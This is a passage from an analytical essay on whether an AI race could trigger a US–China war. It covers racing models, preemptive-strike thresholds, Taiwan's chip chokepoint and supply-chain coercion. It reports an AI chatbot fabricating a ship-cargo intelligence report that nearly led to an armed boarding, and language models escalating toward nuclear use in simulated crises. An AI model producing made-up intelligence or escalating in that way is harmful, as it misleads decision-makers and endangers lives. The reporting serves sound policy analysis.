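Suppose the prize is worth 5 and the AGI has a 90% chance of being safe. Deploying it is worth 4.5 − 10 − 1 = −6.5, and waiting for the rival to deploy is worth −10. Both countries would be better off if nobody deployed, but each prefers to go first. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". This range gets larger as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

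This result depends heavily on assuming that the rival will certainly deploy. If there were only a 50% chance, waiting would be worth −5, and the prize would have to be larger than about 6.7 to justify deployment. The damage would matter again, because waiting might prevent it. Abraham and colleagues found that large risks could make an agreement to slow down more stable. Tan says the results differ because that study modelled the choice before a race begins, while this model starts with the race under way.

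A threat of sabotage could in principle help, though Tan doesn't analyse MAIM. It could make the rival less likely to deploy. It could also penalise the country that deploys first, and this penalty wouldn't cancel out because the other country wouldn't suffer it. In the example, a penalty of 10 that was certain to be imposed would raise the prize needed to make deploying first worthwhile from 1.1 to 12, the same as in the nuclear standoff. Tan instead proposes a financial penalty, where a developer would lose a large deposit if it deployed an AGI without a safety certificate, along with an agreement to share the prize.

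In the model, the effect of better monitoring depends on how close AGI is. While AGI is far off, a country that can see its rival isn't close can take its time over safety. Near the end, a country that sees its rival about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system of its own. The openness that supporters of MAIM want could therefore make most of the race safer but the last few months more dangerous.

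The suicide region concerns the release of unsafe AI, and neither country in Tan's AGI race can attack the other, so it doesn't show that governments would be equally reckless about bombing data centres. Bombing a nuclear-armed rival would risk retaliation that a country could avoid by waiting, so the possible damage would still count against attacking, as in the nuclear formula.

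## Could fear or error start a war that neither side wants?

The United States and China could end up at war even if both preferred peace. One might strike first because it wrongly believed the other was about to attack. Or one side's forces might act on false information and provoke a response that nobody had planned for.

### How fear feeds on itself

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling analysed how fear could start a war that neither side wants, a danger he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Even if the burglar wanted only to leave and the householder was happy to let him, each might shoot for fear that the other would, and each would know that the other was thinking the same thing.

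A small game shows when fear becomes a reason to attack. Count peace as a loss of 0. A country that strikes first loses a, mostly because the enemy retaliates with whatever weapons survive. A country that waits and suffers a first strike loses b, which is larger. Suppose the other side will strike with probability p, and leave aside the case where both strike at once. Striking costs a for certain, while waiting costs pb on average, so striking is better when

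p > a/b

If a is 80 and b is 100, a government should hold back unless it thinks the chance of an attack is above 80%. If AI then helps it destroy or jam more of the enemy's forces, so that a falls to 30, the threshold falls to 30%, even though the AI is still far from making a disarming first strike possible.

A lower threshold makes false alarms more dangerous. Suppose a government puts the chance of an attack at 5%, then receives a warning that is ten times as likely to appear when an attack is coming as when it isn't. The odds of an attack rise from 1:19 to 10:19, or about 34%. The government would wait for more evidence if its threshold were 80%, but attack if it were 30%.

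Each side knows that the other has a threshold too. Suppose neither knows exactly what the other would lose by striking first (a), only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 55, while b is still 100. Each also thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will attack whatever happens, out of recklessness or by mistake. Otherwise, the other will attack only if it is frightened enough.

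A fear of 10% is enough to make a government attack if its a is below 10, and one in ten governments falls in that range. The real chance of an attack is therefore 10% + (90% × 10%) = 19%. But a fear of 19% is enough for more governments, which raises the chance again:

| Chance that the other side attacks | Share of non-reckless governments that would then strike first |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 19% | 28% |
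| 35% | 60% |
| 64% | 100% |

Both sides end up certain of an attack, although each is 90% likely to want peace. If a were between 55 and 105 instead, no government would attack because of a 10% fear of attack, so the process would never start. With the lower losses, it also wouldn't start if the initial fear were 4%, because no government has a threshold that low.

These numbers are invented, and the game exaggerates the danger in some ways. If a simultaneous attack meant a loss of 80 for each side, a country with an a of 30 would need to see a 60% chance of attack, not 30%, before striking. Fearon's evidence from July 1914 also suggests that real leaders rarely reason this way, and governments can talk to each other for much longer than Schelling's householder and burglar could. Still, anything that reduces the losses from striking first makes small fears and mistakes matter more.

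### Why is a rival's AI so hard to judge?

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. A similar mistake about AI could last much longer, because satellites can't show how good a rival's algorithms are.

In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, the political scientist Sarah Kreps builds on Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. The dilemma is worst when nobody can tell defensive measures from offensive ones, and AI makes them hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in American military software so that engineers can repair them could probably find flaws in Chinese software too.

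Companies add to the confusion, because they build the best models and don't always want what their governments want. If an American company stopped selling access to its newest model because it feared being copied, Chinese intelligence might conclude that the Pentagon had taken over the project. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, adds that a country can run a data centre on another country's territory, so even a good count of the chips inside a country's borders could be misleading.

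### Would faster progress be safer?

Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when everybody expects powerful AI but nobody knows who is close to it. The early nuclear age was similar. From 1945 to 1962, Washington and Moscow were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If countries could get through the uncertain period quickly, and see enough of each other's progress, they would have less time in which to miscalculate. Kreps thinks it would be enough for them to share test results, the size of their computing facilities and some information about new systems, without publishing their models.

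AGI might also help governments understand each other, for example by estimating how Beijing would interpret a blockade or what sanctions would do to both sides' economies. Kreps imagines governments and companies building their own simulation systems but testing them with shared methods. If the American and Chinese systems gave similar forecasts, leaders in both countries would at least argue from similar expectations.

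Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger. It took a long time to make the Cold War fairly stable, and the two sides set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. Racing also tempts developers to cut corners. Brundage says AI companies used to hold some models back for many months, but by 2025 were giving outside testers only days or weeks. The three leading companies each stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

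The fastest danger Brundage describes is a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to each other before people understand what is happening. The name comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and American share prices fell by about 9%, then mostly recovered within about half an hour. The fall ended after an exchange automatically paused trading in one contract for five seconds, but nobody could impose a pause like that on two countries' armed forces.

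Part of the disagreement is about timing. Writing in 2025, Kreps expected AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage expected computers to do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Hurrying might well be worth some risk if it cut short a generation of mutual suspicion, but if the uncertain period will last only two years anyway, hurrying would shorten the suspicion only a little and leave much less time to prepare. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic fits Brundage's timetable better.

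Kreps's argument also depends on progress being both fast and open, and speed and openness tend to conflict in a race. Kreps acknowledges that a country could lose out by opening up if its rival doesn't. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment are an example. The case for openness therefore seems much stronger than the case for speed.

Kreps also accepts that AI systems sometimes produce made-up information, which could cause escalation if people trusted it and passed it on through several stages of a decision. Something very similar had happened by the following spring.

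### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

The mistake began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot for intelligence about the ship's manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report that looked like any other.

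The military already had aircraft in the air, and two of CNN's four anonymous sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. Officials then looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the mistake and called off the operation. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) says they called it off shortly before the planned interception. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying.

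One of the sources said that the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, goes further and says that the incident could have led to human extinction. That is possible, but many more things would have had to go wrong. In 1993, with no AI involved, the United States wrongly accused a Chinese ship called the *Yinhe* of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. An armed boarding in 2026, by a country already at war in the region, would have been more dangerous, especially if the crew had resisted or a Chinese warship had been nearby.

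People made every decision in the incident, and the AI didn't control any weapon. They had time to check the original evidence but did so only after the aircraft had taken off. The incident didn't involve a fear of surprise attack.

It is unclear how often this happens. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior Democrats, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for independent investigations of the ship incident and of an American strike on Minab in Iran, where an AI targeting system had reportedly used outdated map data. They also asked whether there had been other serious failures that the public hadn't heard about. Wilkinson's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (2026) reports that in October the senior minority members of two House committees requested a closed-door briefing on President Trump's use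 of AI to inform military operations.

CNN found that different parts of the US military and intelligence services use different AI systems, with no single standard for checking the results. Telling people to check may not be enough. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton business school research on "cognitive surrender", in which people using language models spent less and less time looking for errors and relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong.

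### What happens in simulated crises?

Crises like these are rare, so researchers also study them through games. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND game in which players had to respond to a Chinese crash programme to build AGI. Partway through, they learned that a leading American company believed it had reached AGI and wanted direct government support. The players discussed their options with a simulated national security adviser.

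The players' advice depended heavily on what they already believed about AI. Those who expected AGI to give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those procedures are often slow, but they give officials a chance to notice that a report is wrong. Players' estimates of the advantage from AGI also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China less stable. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

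In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran simulations in which a single language model made the decisions for eight imaginary countries. In each of 14 turns, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, from peaceful negotiation to a full nuclear attack. All five models tested tended to escalate, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the extra training that makes a chatbot safer. According to the military news site SOFX, findings like these added to doubts in the US military about generative AI.

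Newer models haven't necessarily been more restrained. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model surrendered or fully gave in. GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games but far more willing to escalate in games with a deadline. A government that thinks its rival is months away from superintelligence would face similar time pressure.

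These percentages don't show how likely a real nuclear war is. The designers decide what the players can do and how the crisis begins. A game about nuclear escalation also encourages players to escalate, and nobody dies if they make a mistake. A language model may also be imitating the many stories and strategy books in its training data in which crises get worse. Games with human players have similar limits and are usually run only a few times. A decision with a one in three chance of occurring in each game would still have about a 9% chance of never occurring in six games.

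Comparisons are more informative than totals. For example, if games with and without a deadline offer the same list of options, that list can't explain a difference between them. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national security experts with language models in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly on particular actions, and could be more aggressive. These differences are a good reason not to use a language model as a stand-in for a human leader when planning for a crisis or predicting what Beijing will do.

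### Less time to decide

AI could give leaders more time to think. If software assessed a missile warning in one minute instead of ten, the president would have nine more minutes to decide. But armed forces may use the time they save to act sooner, especially if they expect the enemy to do the same. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that in the war with Iran, AI tools including Anthropic's Claude sifted data and flagged possible targets far faster than people could. An enemy that expects such fast targeting has a reason to fire its missiles before it loses them.

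*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a slower version of the same problem, in which defence planners rely on AI recommendations they can't explain and that fail in unfamiliar situations. A crisis between nuclear powers would almost certainly be unfamiliar. There has never been a nuclear war to learn from, so any AI advising on one has to rely on simulations, theory and a few close calls.

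One of those close calls shows why human judgement can matter. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. A programmer could have given a computer the same rule, but only by thinking of it beforehand. Petrov could also have been wrong, and a person under pressure won't always be so sceptical, particularly if the warning comes with a confident explanation from an AI.

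### Who controls nuclear weapons?

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022 to keep humans in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. Russia was not part of either statement. American and Chinese leaders discussed AI again in 2026, but these pledges are still political promises without inspections. An inspector would have to examine the computers in a nuclear command system, which no country is likely to allow.

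American policy has also become less clear. Rules issued with Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 forbade agencies to use AI to remove humans from critical steps in a president's nuclear decisions. IANS reports that the senators who wrote about the Chinese ship criticised the Trump administration for revoking the memorandum. The revocation removed these rules just as the Pentagon was trying to become an "AI-first" force. It didn't give a computer control of any missiles, and Congress had separately endorsed human control, though in less detail, in its defence law for 2025.

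The word "informing" in the 2022 commitment matters because a president could personally decide to launch, as the Biden–Xi agreement requires, after reading an AI-generated report as wrong as the one about the ship. Keeping a human in charge does little good if everything that person knows about the crisis comes from the same faulty system.

The best argument for automating retaliation comes from Schelling's model. If a country's retaliation didn't depend on its leaders surviving, its enemy would lose more by striking first. In the earlier example, this could raise *a* from 30 back to 80 and the enemy's threshold from 30% to 80%. The enemy would then have less to gain from attacking in a panic, but everyone would depend on the automated system never making a mistake. If the system had a 1% chance each year of launching in error, there would be about an 18% chance of an accidental nuclear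 attack within 20 years.

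## Does Taiwan's role in chipmaking make war there more likely?

Taiwan is probably the most likely place for a war between the United States and China to begin. It is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people that Beijing claims as part of China, and the United States sells it weapons. Its factories also make most of the chips used for advanced AI. If the two governments come to believe that AI will determine who dominates the world, both will care more about those factories, but this could make an attack more or less likely.

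### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip starts as a design for connecting billions of tiny switches called transistors. Large American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom do most of the design work, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The biggest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

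The foundry builds the chip in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon about the size of a dinner plate. For each layer, machines print a pattern with ultraviolet light, then etch it and add new material. The whole process takes months. Each generation of the technology has a name such as 5-nanometre or 3-nanometre, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The leading AI chips of 2025 used the 3- to 5-nanometre generations.

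The resulting logic chips do the calculations, but they need very fast access to data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. In the final stage, packaging, TSMC mounts the logic chips and the memory side by side on a single base, using a process it calls CoWoS. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) considers memory and packaging as important as the logic chip.

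The world depends on Taiwan mainly for making and packaging logic chips. TSMC has the vast majority of capacity for the 3- and 5-nanometre generations and essentially controls CoWoS, an advanced packaging technology, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components*. This makes Taiwan a chokepoint, because so few suppliers control these stages of the supply chain that losing them would halt the rest.

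Packaging may be the harder part to replace. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips. Most of the other logic chips went into products such as phones and laptops. In an emergency, the United States could ask factories outside Taiwan to make AI chips instead of phone chips. But adapting the designs to another company's factory might take a year or more, and few places could package the chips. TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) finds that some packaging orders are already going to the American companies Amkor and Intel and the Taiwanese company SPIL.

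### How much comes from Taiwan?

About 90% of the logic chips advanced enough for AI are made in Taiwan, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. This figure is the most relevant to AI because other common figures measure TSMC's share of broader markets. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) gives its share of foundry revenue, which includes older chips for cars and household appliances. Zeng's *Foundry 2.0* (2026) forecasts a share of only 44% for 2026, but for a wider industry that includes companies making chips for themselves.

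TSMC is building a lot of capacity abroad, especially in Arizona, where it has raised its planned investment to $265 billion (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Its first Arizona factory has been making 4-nanometre chips since late 2024. Zhang's (张) *台积电法说会* ("TSMC's earnings call") reports that the second will make 3-nanometre chips from the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned. TSMC said in 2022 that the two factories would make more than 600,000 wafers a year, or about 50,000 a month. For comparison, Zeng puts TSMC's worldwide target for 3-nanometre chips alone at 165,000 wafers a month.

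Japan is further behind, with 3-nanometre production due in 2028. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company puts its newest generation of chips in Taiwan because the factories making them have to work closely with its researchers. TSMC began making 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan in late 2022, nearly five years before it will start making them in Arizona. The company also plans 13 more advanced factories and packaging plants in Taiwan.

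Mainland China's largest foundry, SMIC, had 5.4% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, just behind Samsung's 5.9%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). That share overstates SMIC's strength in AI, because much of its revenue comes from older kinds of chip. Hart (2026), in *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race*, puts SMIC's best reliable process one to two generations behind TSMC's.

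### Could China capture the factories and use them?

The simplest argument that chips make war more likely is that China might invade Taiwan to seize its chip factories, which would give China the world's best chip industry and deprive the United States of it. In 2022 Chen Wenling, an economist at a Chinese government think tank, said that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those against Russia.

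But the factories might be nearly useless to whoever captured them. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, told CNN that an invasion would make them inoperable, because they need constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Foreign companies provide the machines, spare parts, chemicals and design software. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced printing machines, can reportedly disable them remotely. Even if it didn't, the machines would gradually break down if their makers stopped servicing them.

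TSMC also imports gases such as helium, and Taiwan imports most of its fuel. In April 2026, after the war with Iran had disrupted supplies from the Middle East, the company told investors that it had spare stocks of gases and that the government had secured enough liquefied natural gas to last until at least May. An occupied Taiwan under sanctions would have much more trouble finding replacement supplies.

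Liao (2026), in *Chip competition is getting fierce*, argues that TSMC's real strength is how well it combines customers' requirements, process control, equipment and packaging, and that this system may be the hardest in the world to copy. Many of the engineers who run it might flee, refuse to work or die in the fighting. Wei says that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new generation, build the factories and reach full production, so a captured TSMC would soon fall behind even if its existing factories kept running.

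The United States or Taiwan might also destroy the factories first. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, said in 2023 that America and its allies would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands. After similar American suggestions, Taiwan's defence minister said his forces would not tolerate anyone blowing up the island's facilities.

China could still learn something from captured machines and documents, and might persuade or force some engineers to help its own companies. These gains would be a bonus if China invaded for other reasons, but they don't seem nearly large enough to motivate an invasion.

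### Would China gain by stopping production?

China could hurt American AI by bombing Taiwan's chip factories, cutting off their electricity or blockading the island. Its aim would then be denial, which means depriving the United States of chips without expecting to get any itself.

Suppose State A has 100 units of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, and gets 50 more each year from Taiwan. State B has 20 and makes 10 a year at home. A has five times as much compute as B and keeps that ratio as both grow. If Taiwan's output stops, A's lead shrinks every year, even though B makes chips no faster than before.

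| Time since production stopped | A's lead if Taiwan had kept producing | A's lead without Taiwan | A's lead if A can make 14 of its 50 units elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 1 year | 5 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 |
| 2 years | 5 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 5 years | 5 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |

B would take eight years to catch up, even if A got no new chips in that time. A would also keep its original 100 units, which might be enough to build superintelligence. If other countries punished B by cutting off the materials and tools its own factories need, limiting it to 5 new units a year, A would still have 3.3 times as many units as B after two years.

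In another respect, the example understates the effect. The world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to a report covered by the Taipei Times (2026). At that rate, A would have expected to go from 100 units to 330 in the first year, so losing Taiwan would deprive it of up to 230 units instead of 50. A government that expects the next year or two of AI development to be decisive might find it very attractive to deprive a rival of that much computing power.

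China might get some of the benefit without a war, by sabotaging the factories. In August 2018 a computer virus halted several TSMC factories for up to three days, apparently by accident. Klingler-Vidra (2026) notes in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* that even days or weeks without production would affect supplies and prices of many products. But to change the balance of power in AI, China would have to keep the factories shut for much longer, and it would find it hard to deny sabotage on that scale.

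### What would China lose?

In 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of its annual output. In the first year, China's economy would be about 17% smaller than it would otherwise have been, and America's about 7%. The estimate assumes that the United States joins the war, that Taiwan's chip production stops, and that trade between China and America's allies largely breaks down. A blockade without a war would reduce China's output by about 9% and America's by about 3%.

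Other estimates depend on different assumptions. The research company Rhodium Group calculated in 2022 that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, not counting the effects of sanctions or any military response. World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk* describes a 2022 report in which the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, warned of a historic economic crisis if the United States lost Taiwan's chips. The association's members want governments to support chip factories, so it has an interest in emphasising the danger. Nobody has experience of losing a supplier this important, so all these figures could be badly wrong.

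Losing 17% of a year's output would be a large loss for B to accept in order to narrow A's lead. If there is also a 5% chance of a nuclear war that would destroy the equivalent of ten years' output, the expected loss rises by half a year's output, to about two-thirds. For an economy the size of China's, this is about $13 trillion, or fifty times what TSMC plans to invest in Arizona. China can't simply buy similar factories, because export controls stop it from buying the best machines, but it could pay for an enormous amount of its own research with a small part of that sum.

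The result changes if B is frightened enough. If B sees a 20% chance that A's lead will end in B's subjugation, and considers that as bad as losing ten years' output, its expected loss is two years' output. An attack that cut this risk by a third would then gain B about as much as it would lose by attacking. These figures are invented, but attacking to deny a rival chips makes sense only for a government that believes both that superintelligence would be decisive and that fewer new chips would prevent the rival from building it. There is little evidence that Beijing believes the first, let alone both.

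### Do the factories protect Taiwan?

The opposite view is that Taiwan's chip industry deters an attack. The journalist Craig Addison called this the "silicon shield" in 2000. China's electronics industry needs Taiwanese chips, so a war that stopped the supply would severely damage China's economy along with the rest of the world's. The United States needs the chips too, so China also has to worry that an attack would bring America into the war.

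It is hard to tell how well the shield works, because China hasn't invaded Taiwan but also didn't invade in the decades before Taiwan had an important chip industry. Russia's attack on Ukraine in 2022 shows that a government may accept heavy economic losses for a territory it considers its own, though Russia probably expected a quick victory. The shield should be more effective against a leader who is comfortable with the status quo than against one who thinks China is about to lose Taiwan for good.

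American export controls have weakened one part of the shield. Hart reports that they prevent TSMC from making its most advanced chips for China's largest technology companies. In the example, if B also bought 10 units a year from Taiwan, a stoppage would halve its growth and give it a reason to keep the factories open. If B couldn't buy those chips, it would lose less from a stoppage. But China still buys large numbers of less advanced chips from Taiwan, and most of the economic damage in Bloomberg's war scenario would remain even if it bought none.

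### Would the United States fight for the chips?

American law requires the United States to supply Taiwan with arms for its defense, but not to send forces. Washington has deliberately left open what it would do in a war. Chips give it a reason to intervene separate from defending democracy or its credibility with allies, and that reason becomes stronger as American companies spend more on AI.

Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, thinks Taiwan's chipmaking is a bad reason to fight. He argues that the United States shouldn't risk war with China, a nuclear power, close to the Chinese coast and over an interest that matters far more to Beijing than to most Americans. He also warns that TSMC's investment in Arizona could work like a bribe, by giving the United States a larger economic stake in protecting Taiwan.

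New factories in America should eventually have the opposite effect, because they make the ones in Taiwan easier to replace. But Goldstein may be right about the next few years, while the Arizona factories still rely on TSMC's engineers and research in Taiwan. He may also be right that protecting the factories is a poor reason for war, because a war would probably destroy them or stop them from working.

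China is less likely to attack Taiwan if it expects America to intervene. If it doesn't expect that and attacks, America's interest in Taiwan's chips makes a war between two nuclear powers more likely.

In 2023 CSIS published the results of 24 war games in which China invaded Taiwan in 2026. The invasion usually failed, but the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and thousands of troops within weeks. The games assumed that neither side used nuclear weapons. A later series by CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology allowed them, and the pressure to use them was greatest when China's invasion was failing.

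CSIS also ran 26 war games about a blockade and published the results in 2025. Taiwan's weak point was energy, and its natural gas ran out in about ten days. China could therefore stop the chip factories without firing at them, though many of the games still escalated to fighting. All these games began after China had decided to act, so they can't show how likely that decision is.

### Who gains by waiting?

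Moving chip production abroad reduces what China could gain by attacking Taiwan. The research firm TrendForce estimates that the United States will have about 28% of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity by 2030, according to SemiMedia. If State A could make the same share of its new chips outside Taiwan, it would still get 14 of its 50 units a year without Taiwan's supply. Its lead after two years would then be 3.2 to 1 instead of 2.5 to 1 (last column of the table).

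Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that the United States make chips domestically to avoid the risks around Taiwan. This should make the United States less vulnerable once the factories are ready. But if a Chinese government wanted to slow American AI by attacking Taiwan, it would have a reason to attack before then, while it could still do the most damage.

A Chinese government that cared mostly about Taiwan itself would have a reason to wait. The United States will have less need to defend Taiwan once it can get chips elsewhere, and SMIC's progress should make China less vulnerable to sanctions. Many Taiwanese worry about losing American protection. The Stimson Center finds that American pressure to move chipmaking off the island has reduced their trust in the United States and raised doubts about the silicon shield.

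How quickly this happens depends on the factories. The Trump administration wants domestic production to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term, a goal Taiwan's government has called impossible. According to Stimson Center research, most advanced chips will probably keep coming from Taiwan for the foreseeable future because of its skilled workforce and concentration of suppliers. Packaging could also hold back production in Arizona, where TSMC was still applying for permits to build a packaging plant in early 2026, according to a transcript on SemiWiki.

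The United States has no reason to start a war over factories that already supply it, but it may feel it has to respond immediately to a Chinese blockade, since each month without new chips would reduce its lead. After 2030 it could probably negotiate for longer. Helping Taiwan store more fuel would also give both governments more time, and could be done much sooner than building factories.

### Beijing's older reasons

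China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the chip industry. The Communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, and the defeated Nationalist government fled to the island. Mao was preparing an invasion in 1950 when the Korean War began and the United States sent its navy to the Taiwan Strait. Further crises followed in 1954 and 1958, decades before TSMC was founded in 1987.

Beijing says it wants peaceful reunification but won't renounce force. Its Anti-Secession Law of 2005 authorises "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, if something happens that would bring about secession, or if peaceful reunification becomes completely impossible. The law doesn't mention chips or technology. Official statements don't prove what leaders think in private, but the Communist Party has spent decades telling the Chinese public that Taiwan is part of China, and losing it could threaten the party's hold on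 power. The party's leaders have made no comparable commitment to winning an AI race.

American officials also discuss the danger mostly in military and political terms. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, but US intelligence agencies assessed in March 2026 that Chinese leaders did not plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification.

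Chips are more likely to affect the timing or course of a war over Taiwan than to be its main cause. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. This could happen even if neither Beijing nor Washington wanted to fight over AI. For example, Beijing might blockade the island after a Taiwanese election as a limited way to pressure a new president. American officials who thought they were close to superintelligence could easily see the blockade as an attempt to cut off their chips.

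## What else in the AI supply chain could provoke a war or become a target?

A Taiwanese foundry can't make AI chips without Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, and the finished chips are of little use without Korean memory and a large data centre. A government that wanted to slow a rival's AI could interfere at any of these points, though probably by different means at each.

| Place | What AI depends on there | Most plausible danger |
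|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | The only maker of the most advanced lithography machines | Economic coercion |
| South Korea | Roughly 80% of high-bandwidth memory | Armed attack, in a war that began for other reasons |
| Japan | About 90% of photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used to print chips | Economic coercion or sabotage |
| China | About 90% of rare-earth refining and nearly all gallium | Economic coercion |
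| United States | About three-quarters of AI computing power, by Epoch AI's 2025 count | Sabotage |
| The Gulf | New data centres, including a planned 5-gigawatt project in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Armed attack |

### Machines, memory and chemicals

Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs to print the circuit patterns of its best chips. Bombing ASML would mean attacking a NATO member, and it would hardly affect chip production at first, because foundries would keep using the machines they already own.

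Economic pressure is much easier, and ASML already faces it from both China and the United States. China provided 42% of its sales in the third quarter of 2025, and TrendForce notes that critical components of its machines depend on Chinese rare earths. The US Congress is considering the MATCH Act. According to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, the bill would make allies tighten their export controls on China or face American restrictions on their chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell extreme ultraviolet machines to China, but the company still sells older models there. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

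The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). If the bill passes, the Dutch government plans to consider countermeasures with the European Union and to ask Washington not to enforce it. The Dutch parliament has also written to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is supposed to protect, as The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports. The two countries are allies, and their dispute is unlikely to lead to fighting.

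South Korea's memory factories are more exposed to war. Some of the largest are about 100 km from the North Korean border, within range of many of the North's missiles. North Korea has no obvious reason to start a war over memory chips, but if one began for other reasons, the factories could easily stop working. Micron, the only other large supplier, couldn't quickly replace their output.

Japan has used chip materials for coercion. In 2019 it restricted exports of photoresists and two other materials to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour, though it said the reason was security. South Korean companies found other suppliers and kept their factories running, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. Sabotage could do more damage before anyone noticed. In 2019 a bad batch of photoresist accidentally ruined so many wafers at a TSMC factory that the company lost about $550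 million in revenue that quarter, and a saboteur could try to cause something similar.

### Did an embargo cause the Pacific War?

People who worry that chip controls could provoke China often point to Japan in 1941. When Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina that July, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Japan bought about 80% of its oil from America and could no longer pay for it, so the shipments stopped. Britain and the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, imposed similar restrictions.

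Japan had at most about two years of oil in reserve. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, compared the country to a patient who might die in an operation but would certainly die without one. On 7 December Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, and soon invaded the Dutch East Indies to take the oil fields.

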